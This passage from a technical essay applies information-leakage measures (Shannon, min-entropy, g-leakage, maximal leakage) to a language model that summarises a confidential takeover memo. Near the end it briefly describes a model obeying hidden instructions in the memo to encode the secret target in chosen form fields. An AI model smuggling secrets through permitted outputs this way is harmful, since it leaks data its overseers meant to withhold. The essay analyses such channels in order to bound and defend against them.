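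A better reason to keep Shannon leakage is that it is additive. The sector summary contains only the sector, so it should leak as much about the sector as about the firm. Shannon leakage is 1.75 bits in both cases. Min-entropy leakage is 2 bits about the firm but only 1 bit about the sector, because a reader who guesses "software" without seeing the summary is right half the time.

Min-entropy leakage can be larger for part of a secret than for the whole. Suppose a reader gives the shipping firm a 40 percent chance of being the target and divides the rest equally among the other seven firms, and a summary reveals only whether the target is the shipping firm. The reader's chance of naming the target rises from 0.40 to 0.49, a leakage of 0.28 bits. The chance of correctly guessing whether it is the shipping firm rises from 0.6 to 1, a leakage of 0.74 bits. The rule that a summary leaks no more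 about one fact than about the whole document holds for Shannon leakage but not for min-entropy leakage, so anyone who measures a large secret to reassure people about its parts needs to use Shannon leakage.

Malacaria also cites a theorem by Nakamura that makes Shannon entropy unique in this respect. Up to the choice of unit, entropy is the only continuous function of the groups' probabilities that has two properties. It adds up over independent observations, and its value for two observations together is never more than the sum of their separate values minus the value of what they have in common.

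Shannon leakage is also zero only when the summary and the secret are independent, whereas min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the output is informative. Alvim and colleagues give an example in which one patient in 125 has cancer, and a test is positive for 90 percent of patients with cancer and 7 percent of those without it. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 to 9.4 percent. "No cancer" is still the best guess, so vulnerability does not change and min-entropy leakage is zero. Shannon leakage is small but positive, at about 0.02 bits. A summary that hints at a rare diagnosis could likewise have zero min-entropy leakage.

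### Counting guesses

Entropy also says something about an observer who can keep guessing until one guess is right. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that when a secret has entropy H of at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least:

2^H / 4 + 1

The program that prints 5 bits of a 32-bit number leaves 27 bits of entropy, so the lower bound on the average number of guesses is 33.6 million. The true average is 67.1 million. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021) later found the best possible bound of this type for large entropies and refined it for finite candidate sets. They were interested in side-channel attacks, where evaluators want to know the number of guesses but can calculate entropy more easily.

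Smith's example still counts against Shannon leakage despite the bound. For the 64-bit all-or-nothing program, the bound correctly implies that the observer needs more than ten quadrillion guesses on average, but the observer's first guess is right an eighth of the time.

One can also measure the average number of guesses directly. This quantity, *guessing entropy* or *guesswork*, assumes that the reader tries the candidates in order of falling probability:

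G(X) = 1 · p(x₁) + 2 · p(x₂) + 3 · p(x₃) + …

Before reading the takeover summary, the reader would need 4.5 guesses on average. Afterwards, the average is 1 guess for shipping or mining, 1.5 for retail and 2.5 for software. The overall average is then 1.875, so the summary reduces the average by 2.625 guesses.

Massey showed that entropy gives no useful upper limit on guesswork. Suppose one value has probability 99.998 percent and 999,999 others share the rest equally. The entropy is below 0.001 bits, yet finding the secret takes 11 guesses on average, because in the rare cases where the first guess fails, it takes an average of 500,000 more. The average of 11 poorly describes a secret that the first guess almost always finds.

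Guesswork suits secrets an attacker can test guesses against, such as passwords and keys. It suits most summaries less well, because the reader often can't check a guess. For example, the reader of a takeover memo can't confirm a guess until the deal is public.

In *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024) define a stricter variant as the greatest proportional saving in guesses about any property of the secret, including properties that involve chance. They prove that the leakage from a single output y is the logarithm of the largest value of p(x)/p(x|y) over the secrets x. The leakage is therefore infinite for any summary that rules out a candidate. In the takeover case, the word "software" does this by cutting the probability of the shipping firm from 1/8 to zero.

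That makes the measure unsuitable when the permitted content itself rules out candidates. But it gives a new meaning to local differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output may differ from one secret to another. A channel's privacy level equals the worst value of the single-output measure over all priors and outputs.

### Gain functions

Vulnerability assumes a reader who must name the secret exactly, in one try, and gains nothing from anything else. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, replaced this assumption with a *gain function*, g(w, x), which states what the reader gets from choosing w when the secret is x. The choice w need not be a candidate secret. It can be a property, an approximate value, a list of several guesses or a decision to do nothing. The reader picks whichever choice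 has the highest expected gain:

V_g(X) = max Σ p(x) · g(w, x)

V_g(X|Y) = Σ max Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · g(w, x)

g-leakage = log₂(V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X))

Each maximum is over the choices w, the sums next to the gains are over the secrets x, and the outer sum in the second line is over the summaries y. If the choices are the candidate secrets, and the gain is 1 for the correct secret and 0 for any other, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

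A reader may only want to know whether the target is the shipping firm. The reader answers "yes" or "no", and the gain is 1 for a correct answer. Without the summary, "no" is right 7/8 of the time. The reader is always right with the summary, since the sector determines the answer. The g-leakage is log₂(8/7), about 0.19 bits, and the difference in expected gain is 1/8. The leakage is low because "no" was already a good guess.

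A low figure is reasonable if the two answers matter equally. It is misleading if the reader works for a rival shipping company and would gain a lot from a correct "yes". If a correct "yes" is worth 7 and a correct "no" is worth 1, either guess has an expected gain of 7/8 before the summary. Afterwards the expected gain doubles to (1/8) · 7 + (7/8) · 1, or 7/4, so the leakage is now 1 bit. Only the value of a correct "yes" has changed. In the cancer example, treating a correct "cancer" as worth 124 times a correct "no cancer" raises the leakage from zero to 0.87 bits.

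Gain functions can also distinguish programs that min-entropy leakage cannot. Smith compared the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals everything but the last three bits. For a 64-bit secret, both have a min-entropy leakage of about 61 bits, and an observer with one guess is right about one time in eight. Under a gain function that allows eight guesses, the observer is certain to find the secret when only three bits are hidden, but still has only about a one in eight chance with the all-or-nothing program.

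The ranking changes if a wrong guess has a cost, for example because it triggers an alarm. Let a right guess be worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no guess 0. An observer of the all-or-nothing program guesses only when it has printed the secret, for an average gain of 1/8. The other program never gives that certainty. A guess would lose 3/4 on average, so the observer does better to stay silent and gains nothing. (A ratio would be impossible here, since the expected gain before seeing any output is zero.)

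When the gains are sums of money, the additive version of g-leakage is the expected profit from reading the summary. Suppose a dishonest employee can buy shares in one of the eight firms before the takeover is public, making $100,000 if the firm is the target and losing $20,000 if it is not. Without the summary, any purchase loses $5,000 on average, so the employee buys nothing. With the summary, the best purchase has the following expected profit:

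| Sector in the summary | Probability | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 1/8 | $100,000 |
| Mining | 1/8 | $100,000 |
| Retail | 1/4 | $40,000 |
| Software | 1/2 | $10,000 |
| Average | | $40,000 |

If the summary merges shipping and mining into one category, the average falls to $25,000. Shannon leakage falls only from 1.75 to 1.5 bits, and a manager could not tell from that drop that the change removes more than a third of the profit.

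The other measures belong to the same family. For Shannon leakage, the reader states a probability for every candidate and scores the logarithm of the probability stated for the true one. The best strategy is to state one's real beliefs, and the average improvement in this score equals the Shannon leakage. For guesswork, the reader chooses an order for trying the candidates and loses one point for each try.

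*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) shows that every vulnerability measure meeting two conditions comes from some gain function. A small change in the reader's beliefs must never make vulnerability jump, and learning which of two distributions applies must never make the reader worse off on average. Choosing a measure therefore means describing what the reader can do and what each outcome is worth, then deciding whether to express leakage as a ratio or a difference.

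### Whether bits measure harm

Leakage measured in bits doesn't reflect what the information is about. Malacaria notes that a coin toss and a presidential election between two candidates both carry at most 1 bit. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, compare a bank customer's ten-digit PIN with the same customer's ten-digit telephone number. Both contain the same amount of information, but leaking the telephone number does far less damage. The number of bits can also depend on notation. With plausible field sizes, the same house takes 129 bits to identify by postal address and 69 bits by map coordinates. An accurate prior would remove much of this discrepancy by ruling out addresses that don't exist, but building one is laborious and error-prone.

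Extending the takeover memo gives a way to test the complaint. Suppose the memo also names the hotel where the two sides met, one of eight that are equally likely and unrelated to the target. The organisation puts the harm from disclosing the target at 100 units and the harm from disclosing the hotel at 1. One summary reveals only the hotel and another only the target. Let the reader guess both facts and gain the stated harm for each correct guess:

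| | Summary reveals the hotel | Summary reveals the target |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| g-leakage | 0.10 bits | 2.99 bits |
| Rise in expected gain | 0.875 units | 87.5 units |

The complaint is right about Shannon and min-entropy leakage, which are identical for the two summaries. The gain function distinguishes the summaries, but only because it puts both facts on one scale. If one team analyses the hotel and another the target, each with its own gain function, both will report a g-leakage of 3 bits. Multiplying every gain by 100 multiplies the expected gain before and after seeing the summary by 100, so their ratio stays the same. The difference in expected gain avoids this problem because it is also multiplied by 100.

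In their work on additive leakage, Alvim and colleagues give an example in which the same ratio corresponds to very different increases in an attacker's chance of success. A system holds 1,000 random ten-bit passwords and reveals one of them. If the attacker needs every password, the chance of success rises from 2^(−10000) to 2^(−9990), a difference of practically zero. If any one password is enough, the chance rises from about 0.001 to 1, a difference of about 0.999. Measured by the ratio, the leakage is 10 bits in both cases.

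So a difference in expected gain can measure harm if the gains are estimates of harm, but a figure in bits does not, even with a gain function. The hard part is then estimating the harm. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider report that people often criticise gain functions for being hard to choose. They propose starting from a *worth assignment*, which gives a value to each field of a record and each combination of fields. No value may be negative, and adding a field may never lower the value of a combination.

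Giving values to combinations of fields is useful because the harm from leaking several fields together often differs from the sum of their separate harms. An encrypted file and its key, for example, each have little value until someone has both. The values should also reflect what one field reveals about another. If postcode, date of birth and gender identify a person 60 percent of the time, the three together should be worth at least 60 percent as much as the person's identity. A harmless-looking detail in a summary may therefore deserve a high value because of what readers can combine it with.

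*Worth of certainty*, one of the measures built on worth assignments, describes a reader who acts only on what is certain. Before the sector summary, such a reader knows nothing for certain about the target. Afterwards the reader is certain one time in four, when the sector is shipping or mining, so at 100 units of harm the expected value is 25. If the summary merges those sectors, the value is zero. This measure lies outside the gain-function family because it jumps when a probability goes from 99.9 percent to 100. The jump makes it risky to use as the only measure for a summary, since a reader who is 99.9 percent sure of the target can do nearly as much damage as one who is certain.

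### Matching the measure to the question

The figures in this table are for the sector summary and a reader who considers the eight firms equally likely.

| What one wants to know | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much uncertainty does the reader lose on average? | Shannon leakage | 1.75 bits |
| By what factor does the chance of naming the target rise? | Min-entropy leakage | 2 bits, a factor of 4 |
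| By how much does that chance rise? | Additive leakage | 3/8 |
| How much does the summary help with a narrower question? | g-leakage | 0.19 bits for "Is it the shipping firm?" |
| What is the summary worth to the reader, or what harm could it do? | Additive g-leakage, with gains in money or harm | $40,000 for the share buyer |
| How many guesses does the reader save? | Fall in guessing entropy | 2.625 guesses |

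For most restricted documents, the best measure to start with is the vulnerability before and after the summary. A manager can understand "one chance in eight became one in two" without knowing what a bit is, and anyone can calculate the ratio and the difference from those two numbers. If a correct guess about one candidate matters much more than one about another, as with a rare diagnosis, a gain function should replace the plain guess. Shannon leakage is also worth reporting if the evaluator wants to divide the total among several facts or check for weak dependence that leaves the best guess unchanged.

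The baseline for leakage beyond the permitted content is again a reader who already has that content. A reader who knows the sector has a 1/2 chance of naming the target. Adding the headquarters city, which gave 1.25 extra bits of Shannon leakage in the earlier example, raises the chance to 1. The extra min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, and the extra additive leakage is 1/2.

All of these calculations need a prior, and g-leakage also needs a gain function. An evaluator who cannot defend either choice usually uses *maximal leakage* instead, which is the largest min-entropy leakage the channel allows under any prior.

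## Capacity as a bound for any reader

An organisation that releases a summary rarely knows who will read it. Staff forward documents, and a reader who knows little today may know more next month. The reader's aims are just as hard to predict. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal until medical researchers link that diet to a disease. A leakage figure calculated for one prior and one gain function may not hold for other readers. The organisation would prefer a figure that depends only on the channel, which it controls, and that holds whatever the reader believes or wants to know.

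The usual solution is to take the largest leakage the channel allows under any prior. *Shannon capacity*, the largest Shannon leakage, comes from communication engineering, where it is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit over a noisy line with almost no errors. Smith says in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that researchers studying anonymity protocols emphasised it because they often had no reasonable prior to assume. *Maximal leakage*, the largest min-entropy leakage, gives the stronger guarantee.

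### The largest entry in each column

Searching through every possible prior sounds hopeless, but maximal leakage takes only one pass over the channel table. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, give a short proof. It starts from the reader's chance of naming the secret after seeing the summary:

V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) · p(y|x)

No p(x) is larger than V(X), the reader's chance before the summary. Putting V(X) in place of every p(x) can therefore only increase the total:

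V(X|Y) ≤ V(X) · Σ max p(y|x)

So the summary can never multiply the reader's chance by more than the sum of the largest entries in the columns. If the reader considers all the secrets equally likely, every p(x) already equals V(X), and the two sides are equal. The sum is therefore the largest possible factor, and its logarithm is the capacity:

Maximal leakage = log₂ Σ max p(y|x)

The sum is over the outputs y, and each maximum is over the secrets x. The prior matters only in determining which secrets are possible, since a reader who has ruled out a secret can delete its row.

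In the takeover table, the largest entry in each of the four sector columns is 1, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Leakage reaches this limit for a reader who considers the eight firms equally likely. If a reader instead gives the shipping firm a 40 percent chance and divides the rest equally among the other seven, the reader's chance of naming the target rises from 0.40 to 0.66, a leakage of 0.72 bits.

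The same reasoning works for any *deterministic* channel, meaning one with a fixed output for each secret. Every output that can occur has a 1 somewhere in its column, so the sum is the number of distinct outputs. Shannon capacity also equals min-entropy capacity. Shannon leakage in such a channel is the entropy of the output, which is highest when all outputs are equally likely, and some prior always makes them so. For the takeover summary, one such prior gives 1/4 each to the shipping and mining firms, 1/8 to each retail firm and 1/16 to each software firm. The four sector names are then equally likely, and Shannon leakage rises from 1.75 bits to 2. Min-entropy leakage under this prior is only 1.46 bits, so a reader with a different prior reaches min-entropy capacity.

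Capacity also resolves the puzzle about Smith's two programs. For a 64-bit secret, the all-or-nothing program has about 2⁶¹ possible outputs and the last-bits program has 2⁹. Both capacities are therefore about 61 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, which makes the first far worse. Braun and colleagues point out that the two capacities can differ when the output involves chance.

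### A summary that is sometimes vague

Suppose the sanitizer model names the sector 90 percent of the time and otherwise writes only "a firm":

| Target named in the memo | "shipping" | "mining" | "retail" | "software" | "a firm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shipping firm | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The mining firm | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Either retail firm (two rows) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
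| Any software firm (four rows) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Largest entry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The largest entries add up to 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.7, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 3.7, or 1.89 bits. For a reader who considers the eight firms equally likely, the chance of naming the target rises from 1/8 to 3.7/8, about 46 percent.

Shannon capacity is a little lower. The words "a firm" appear 10 percent of the time whatever the target is, so the reader learns nothing from them. The other 90 percent of the time, the reader learns the sector, which gives at most 2 bits, so the capacity is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. As with Shannon and min-entropy leakage earlier, the difference comes from the order of averaging and taking logarithms.

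Occasional vagueness is a weak defence by either measure. Merging shipping and mining into one category leaves three possible outputs, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The model would have to omit the sector and write "a firm" a third of the time to reduce maximal leakage to the same level.

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath found a similar pattern in SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. SSH sends each keystroke immediately, so the timing of the packets reveals something about what the user typed. For the same average delay, holding each packet for a random time leaked a third more information than collecting packets and sending them at fixed intervals.

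### Guesses nobody planned for

The proof by Braun and colleagues concerns a reader who wants to guess the secret itself. Issa and colleagues consider a reader who wants to guess something the organisation may never have thought of. They assume only that the document is the sole link between that fact and the summary. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the summary can raise the chance of guessing any such fact, and prove that the formula is the same. If the maximal leakage is L bits, the summary can multiply a reader's chance of guessing any such fact by at most 2 to the power L.

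These facts include ones that the document makes more or less likely without settling. The earlier cancer test, which never changed the best guess about whether a patient had cancer, shows why such facts matter. A clinic has 125 patients, and the reader knows which one has cancer. Someone tests a randomly chosen patient and shows the reader only the result.

If the reader must guess which patient it was, the chance of being right before seeing the test result is 1/125. After a positive result the best guess is the patient with cancer, and after a negative result it is any of the others. The test is positive for 90 percent of patients with cancer and negative for 93 percent of those without it, so the reader is now right with probability (0.90 + 0.93)/125. The result raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of 1.83, or 0.87 bits, which equals the maximal leakage of the test.

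Issa and colleagues show that this construction works in general. They split each possible secret into pieces of equal probability, as the 124 healthy patients split the answer "no cancer", and prove that a reader trying to guess the right piece always gains the full amount.

They then vary what the reader can do, and the bound holds each time:

- The reader may decide what to guess after seeing the summary. This is how people usually read, since a careless phrase can suggest a question that the reader did not have before.
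- The reader may need only an approximate answer, such as the price per share to within a dollar.
- The reader may have several guesses. With two guesses at the takeover target, the chance of including the right firm rises from 2/8 to 6/8, a factor of 3, which is below the limit of 4.
- The reader may value some correct guesses more than others, according to any gain function without negative values.

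The proof for gain functions uses the same trick as before. The reader's expected gain from a summary y, for a choice w, is:

Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · g(w, x)

If no gain is negative, replacing each p(y|x) by the largest entry in its column cannot decrease this total. The total then becomes that largest entry times the expected gain of someone who has not seen the summary. Adding up the columns gives the same limit on the factor. Alvim and colleagues call an earlier version of this result the "Miracle Theorem" because a quantity defined for one kind of guess turned out to limit all the others.

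The condition on negative gains excludes some realistic readers, such as the dishonest employee who could lose $20,000 on a wrong share purchase. The summary raised this employee's expected profit from zero to $40,000, an increase that can't be expressed as a finite factor.

A bound in dollars is still possible, because Alvim and colleagues show that adding a constant to every gain doesn't change how much the summary adds to the expected gain. If someone gives the employee $20,000 in every case, no outcome is negative and the best expected gain without the summary is $20,000. With a maximal leakage of 2 bits, the summary can raise this at most fourfold, to $80,000. The profit from reading the summary is therefore at most $60,000, a bound somewhat above the true figure.

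### Later processing and outside knowledge

Most summaries are changed after the sanitizer model writes them. Someone may translate a summary, another model may shorten it, or a reader may ask an assistant what it implies. By the *data-processing rule*, none of these steps can raise the maximal leakage if whoever performs them has no further access to the document.

The proof again uses the largest entry in each column. Let q(z|y) be the probability that later processing turns summary y into text z. The largest entry in the column for z satisfies:

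max Σ p(y|x) · q(z|y) ≤ Σ q(z|y) · max p(y|x)

Both maxima are over the secrets x, and the sums run over the summaries y. For each y, the probabilities q(z|y) sum to 1 over all texts z. Adding the inequality over all z therefore gives the original sum of column maxima on the right, so the new sum cannot exceed it.

A later step can also limit leakage. If a program reads the summary and releases only one of four fixed labels, at most 2 bits get through, however much the summary reveals. But the rule fails if a translation model opens the original memo to resolve an ambiguous phrase, because the model then has direct access to the document.

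The bound also covers leakage about subjects the document never mentions. Alvim and colleagues use an example from Cynthia Dwork. If someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, a table of women's heights in Lithuania reveals his height, although he is not in the data. Alvim and colleagues prove that such leakage cannot exceed the channel's capacity, whatever connections people later discover.

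All these results require the rows of the table to describe everything that connects the summary to what the reader knows or wants to know. For example, the earlier summary gave only the target's position on the board's shortlist. If the list is in random order, a table with one row per firm has 1/8 in every cell, so the maximal leakage is zero, even though a colleague with the shortlist can identify the target. To account for this colleague, the table needs a row for every combination of firm and order. Each row then contains a single 1, and because there are eight possible outputs, the maximal leakage is 3 bits.

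For the same reason, a bound from the eight-row table does not apply to guesses about whether the takeover talks are failing. To bound guesses about anything in the document, the table would need a row for every possible document.

### Why Shannon capacity is too low

Maximal leakage is never smaller than Shannon capacity and is often larger. For this reason, Issa and colleagues reject the argument that Shannon capacity must be the more cautious choice. That argument relies on the fact that Shannon capacity describes a sender trying to get as much through the channel as possible, while a sanitizer model is supposed to hold information back.

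Braun and colleagues give two channels that show how misleading the lower figure can be. Each has three secrets and three outputs:

| | Channel C | Channel D |
|---|---|---|
| Row for the first secret | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Row for the second secret | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Row for the third secret | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| Shannon capacity | 1/3 bit | 2/3 bit |
| Maximal leakage | 1 bit | 1 bit |

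If the secrets are equally likely, both channels double the reader's chance of a correct guess, from 1/3 to 2/3. Treating the Shannon capacity of channel C as a limit on guessing would wrongly cap this increase at a factor of 1.26.

The gap between Shannon capacity and maximal leakage can be much wider. In an earlier example, a model chose "software" over "technology" with probability 0.51 for one firm's memo and 0.49 for another's. Each word's highest probability across the two memos is 0.51, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.02, or about 0.029 bits. Shannon capacity is about 0.0003 bits, roughly a hundred times smaller. The ratio grows without limit as the two probabilities approach 0.5, so no fixed multiple of Shannon capacity is a reliable bound on guessing.

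Issa and colleagues explain the gap by interpreting Shannon capacity in terms of guesses. They consider a reader who sees the outputs of many independent uses of the channel, and count only facts that this reader can recover almost without error. Shannon capacity is the growth in the chance of guessing those facts, in bits per use. This suits a covert channel, where a sender and a receiver cooperate and can repeat or encode a message until it gets through. But it leaves out guesses that are right only half the time, which may still help the reader of a summary.

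*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes a related objection to mutual information, whose maximum over input distributions is Shannon capacity. Mutual information is an average that suits a channel in constant use, but an adversary may see only one output.

Shannon capacity still limits the average loss of uncertainty. Maximal leakage is at least as large, so it limits that loss too, and calculating it is enough to bound both measures. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a family of measures between the two, with an adjustable parameter α that gives mutual information at α = 1 and maximal leakage as α goes to infinity.

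### How much protection the bound gives

The same bound can be strict for one secret and worthless for another, because it limits a factor and the result depends on the reader's starting chance:

| Reader's chance before the summary | Highest chance after, at 0.1 bits | At 1 bit | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 8 | 13.4% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 in 4 | 26.8% | 50% | 100% |
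| 1 in 2 | 53.6% | 100% | 100% |

A limit of 1 bit allows total disclosure of a yes-or-no secret whose answers are equally likely. To keep a reader's chance of guessing such a secret correctly at or below 55 percent, the maximal leakage must be at most log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits.

Issa and colleagues show that L bits of maximal leakage can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most 1 − 2^(−L), whatever the starting chance. This limit is 75 percentage points at 2 bits and about 7 points at 0.1 bits. The exact maximum rise for a given table is much harder to find. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the rise can reach a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is no known fast method for large cases.

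#### A worst case that may not exist

There may be no reader whose beliefs and aims would make leakage reach the limit. Alvim and colleagues show that, under any prior that rules out no secret, leakage reaches the limit if the value of guessing a secret correctly is inversely proportional to its probability. For the reader who gives the shipping firm a 40 percent chance, correctly guessing any other firm would have to be worth almost five times as much as correctly guessing the shipping firm. The weighting of 124 to 1 in the cancer example is plausible for an insurer but not for most readers. If the organisation knows its readers well, calculating leakage for them directly may justify a lower figure, but the guarantee then depends on its assumptions about them being correct.

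#### Readers with false beliefs

The limit on the factor also assumes that the reader's probabilities are correct, because correcting a false belief can inflate the leakage, as in the earlier examples. *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, by Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, describes a program whose secret is a number from 0 to 3. The program picks 0 or 2 at random and prints its pick if it matches the secret, and otherwise prints −1. The largest entries for each output add up to 2, so the maximal leakage is 1 bit. But if the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and an attacker is certain it is odd, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from zero to 1/2. The final chance still cannot exceed twice the starting chance of someone with accurate beliefs, so the bound should be applied to that person's chance.

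#### Rare summaries

Maximal leakage is an average over summaries, and a single summary can reveal more. The word "shipping" raises the chance of naming the target from 1/8 to 1, a leak of 3 bits, although the channel's maximal leakage is 2 bits. Issa and colleagues accept this if such outputs are rare enough, but not for data such as an individual's medical records. For those they define a stricter measure that uses the worst output instead of the average. Unlike maximal leakage, this measure depends on the reader's prior. If the reader had given the shipping firm one chance in a thousand of being the target, the word "shipping" would leak about 10 bits.

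A compromise is to allow a small probability of failure, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the summary leaks no more than the maximal leakage plus log₂(1/δ) bits. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) studies this kind of trade-off and notes that the extra term is large when δ is small. At δ = 1 percent, the term adds 6.6 bits, which makes the bound useless for a secret with eight candidates.

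#### Permitted content

Maximal leakage counts permitted and forbidden information together. A summary that gives only the permitted sector has a maximal leakage of 2 bits. Adding the headquarters city, which identifies the firm, raises it to 3 bits. For a reader who knows that the target is a software firm, the city raises the chance of guessing the firm from 1/4 to 1, which is a leakage of 2 bits, so the 1-bit difference between the two totals understates what the city reveals to that reader.

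The conditional version defined by Issa and colleagues avoids this mistake. For each piece of permitted content, it keeps only the rows that fit, adds up the largest entry in each column, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The conditional maximal leakage is the highest of these values. The worst sector is software, where four firms produce four different cities, so the leakage is 2 bits. If the model adds no city but chooses between "software" and "technology" as in the earlier example, with probability 0.7 or 0.5 for "software" depending on the row, the largest entries add up to 1.2 and the leakage beyond the sector is 0.26 bits.

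Another way to narrow the question is to measure leakage only about specific secrets. *QuanText* (2026) does this for shared collections of text, with a variant called statistic maximal leakage. It protects chosen facts about the collection as a whole and treats style separately from content, because word choice and length may depend on the content and so reveal a secret.

#### When nobody can fill in the table

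The formula requires the largest probability of each possible output, and nobody can list every summary a language model might write. A *counting bound* requires only the number of possible outputs. Each probability is at most 1, so maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of that number. *Information Leakage Envelopes* points out that this holds for any secret and any computation with a finite set of outputs, even one that uses no randomness. An answer chosen from four fixed phrases can therefore leak at most 2 bits, but there are so many possible paragraphs that the bound for a paragraph is far higher.

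## Guaranteeing an upper bound on leakage

The counting bound for a free-text summary takes one multiplication. Suppose the sanitizer model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes summaries of 150 tokens, about a paragraph. There are 100,000¹⁵⁰ possible summaries, so the bound is:

150 · log₂ 100,000 ≈ 2,490 bits

Allowing shorter summaries as well barely raises the bound. The bound is correct, but it is far too high to guarantee that any short secret is protected. The identity of the takeover target is 3 bits and a four-digit PIN is 13.3, so a summary could disclose 187 PINs and stay within the bound. Even a one-token summary could distinguish among 100,000 candidates.

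A bound on leakage has to count every summary that the model could write of any possible document. Many systems let a model choose only among its highest-scoring tokens at each step, which limits the number of summaries of each document. With 20 choices at each of 150 steps, a document has at most 20¹⁵⁰ possible summaries, which is 648 bits. This figure isn't a bound on leakage, because the 20 tokens differ from one document to the next, so there may be more than 20¹⁵⁰ summaries across all documents.

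### Why free text stays close to the count

Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in the columns, so it could be far below the counting bound if most summaries were improbable for every document. The trouble is that language models can copy. Suppose that for any 150-token passage, there is some document containing it for which the model's summary is exactly that passage with probability 0.9. Every column for a 150-token summary then has an entry of at least 0.9, and the maximal leakage is at least:

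log₂(0.9 · 100,000¹⁵⁰) = 150 · log₂ 100,000 − 0.15

So the worst-case leakage is within about 0.15 bits of the count. Less reliable copying would lower it only slightly. If the model reproduced each passage with a probability of one in a million, the worst-case leakage would fall by 20 bits, to about 2,470.

A worst-case proof has to cover every document, including one that asks the model to repeat a passage word for word, even though a model instructed to summarize rarely copies a whole document and most sequences of 150 tokens are gibberish. To prove a limit of 3 bits, one would have to show that the largest entries average about 2^(−2488), which is far lower than training a model to copy less often achieves.

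Restricting the possible documents lowers the bound. If there are only eight possible memos, maximal leakage is at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because the sum of each column's largest entry can't exceed the number of rows. But the secret is also 3 bits, so the summary could reveal the target every time without exceeding this limit.

### Summaries with fixed options

Restricting what the model can send is a reliable way to lower the bound. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) recommends passing the model's output through an ordinary program that allows only messages of an approved type. Existing program analysers can count the messages that this program accepts, although they can't establish anything useful about a language model's output probabilities.

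For the takeover memo, the summary could be a form with five fields: the sector, the size of the deal, the stage of the talks, the expected quarter and what staff should do. If each field has four options, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to fill in the form, so the maximal leakage is at most 10 bits. This bound holds for any model, prompt and reader, even if the memo contains hidden instructions.

The count has to include everything that can vary. If the model may leave fields blank, each field has five options and the bound rises to 11.6 bits. If it can also choose the order of the fields, the 120 possible orders add 6.9 bits. If the model can influence the minute of the hour in which the form arrives, and readers can see that minute, the bound rises by another 5.9 bits.

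Fixed options make the summary less useful. It can't mention that the deal depends on a regulator's approval unless the form's designer included a field for that. A sixth field with four options would raise the bound by only 2 bits, while a 20-token free-text comment would raise it by 332. Coarse options may also hide differences that matter to the staff.

A second model that has never seen the memo could turn the completed form into a freely worded paragraph. By the data-processing rule, the paragraph would still leak at most 10 bits. It may read better than the form, but it would contain no further facts from the memo.

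*L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, uses a similar split. One agent can read a project's private source code but has no network access, and another can search for papers online but can't read the code. They communicate only by mail. If the private agent sends one message of exactly k bytes, at most 8k bits about the code can reach the outside world, however much the other agent sends. For a 100-byte message, the limit is 800 bits. This limit assumes that the message length is fixed and that every other channel, such as shared files and the timing and number of messages, has been counted or ruled out. *L3M* doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

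#### What a low limit still allows

A 10-bit limit protects long secrets well. Leakage within that limit can raise the chance of guessing a random 128-bit encryption key from 2^(−128) to at most 2^(−118). A four-digit PIN is less safe, since the chance of guessing it could rise from one in 10,000 to about one in ten. The takeover target has no guaranteed protection, because 10 bits is more than enough to identify one of eight firms.

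This can happen without the model breaking any rule. If only one of the eight firms is large enough for the highest price range, an accurate answer about the deal's size identifies it. A model following hidden instructions could also use two of the answers to encode the target's name. Two fields with four options each have 16 combinations, twice the eight needed.

*Quantitative Information-Flow Tracking for Real Systems* (McCamant, 2008) gives an example of the same problem in a census database. Asking whether one named person earns more than $40,000 yields no more bits than asking whether the average resident of Boston does. A limit on bits would stop someone from downloading everyone's income, but it can't distinguish these two questions.

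Making the form smaller soon stops helping, because two possible forms give a bound of 1 bit and a single form gives zero. We cannot prove a limit in between, such as 0.1 bits, by counting possible forms alone.

### Summaries written by rules

Fixed rules can also replace the sanitizer model while keeping some free text. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) does this for AI agents that handle emails, invoices and similar records. It treats the agent as the lower-cleared reader because an attacker may have taken control of it. A trusted program stores each protected record and gives the agent a reference ID and a short summary. For an invoice, the summary might contain the vendor, amount and due date.

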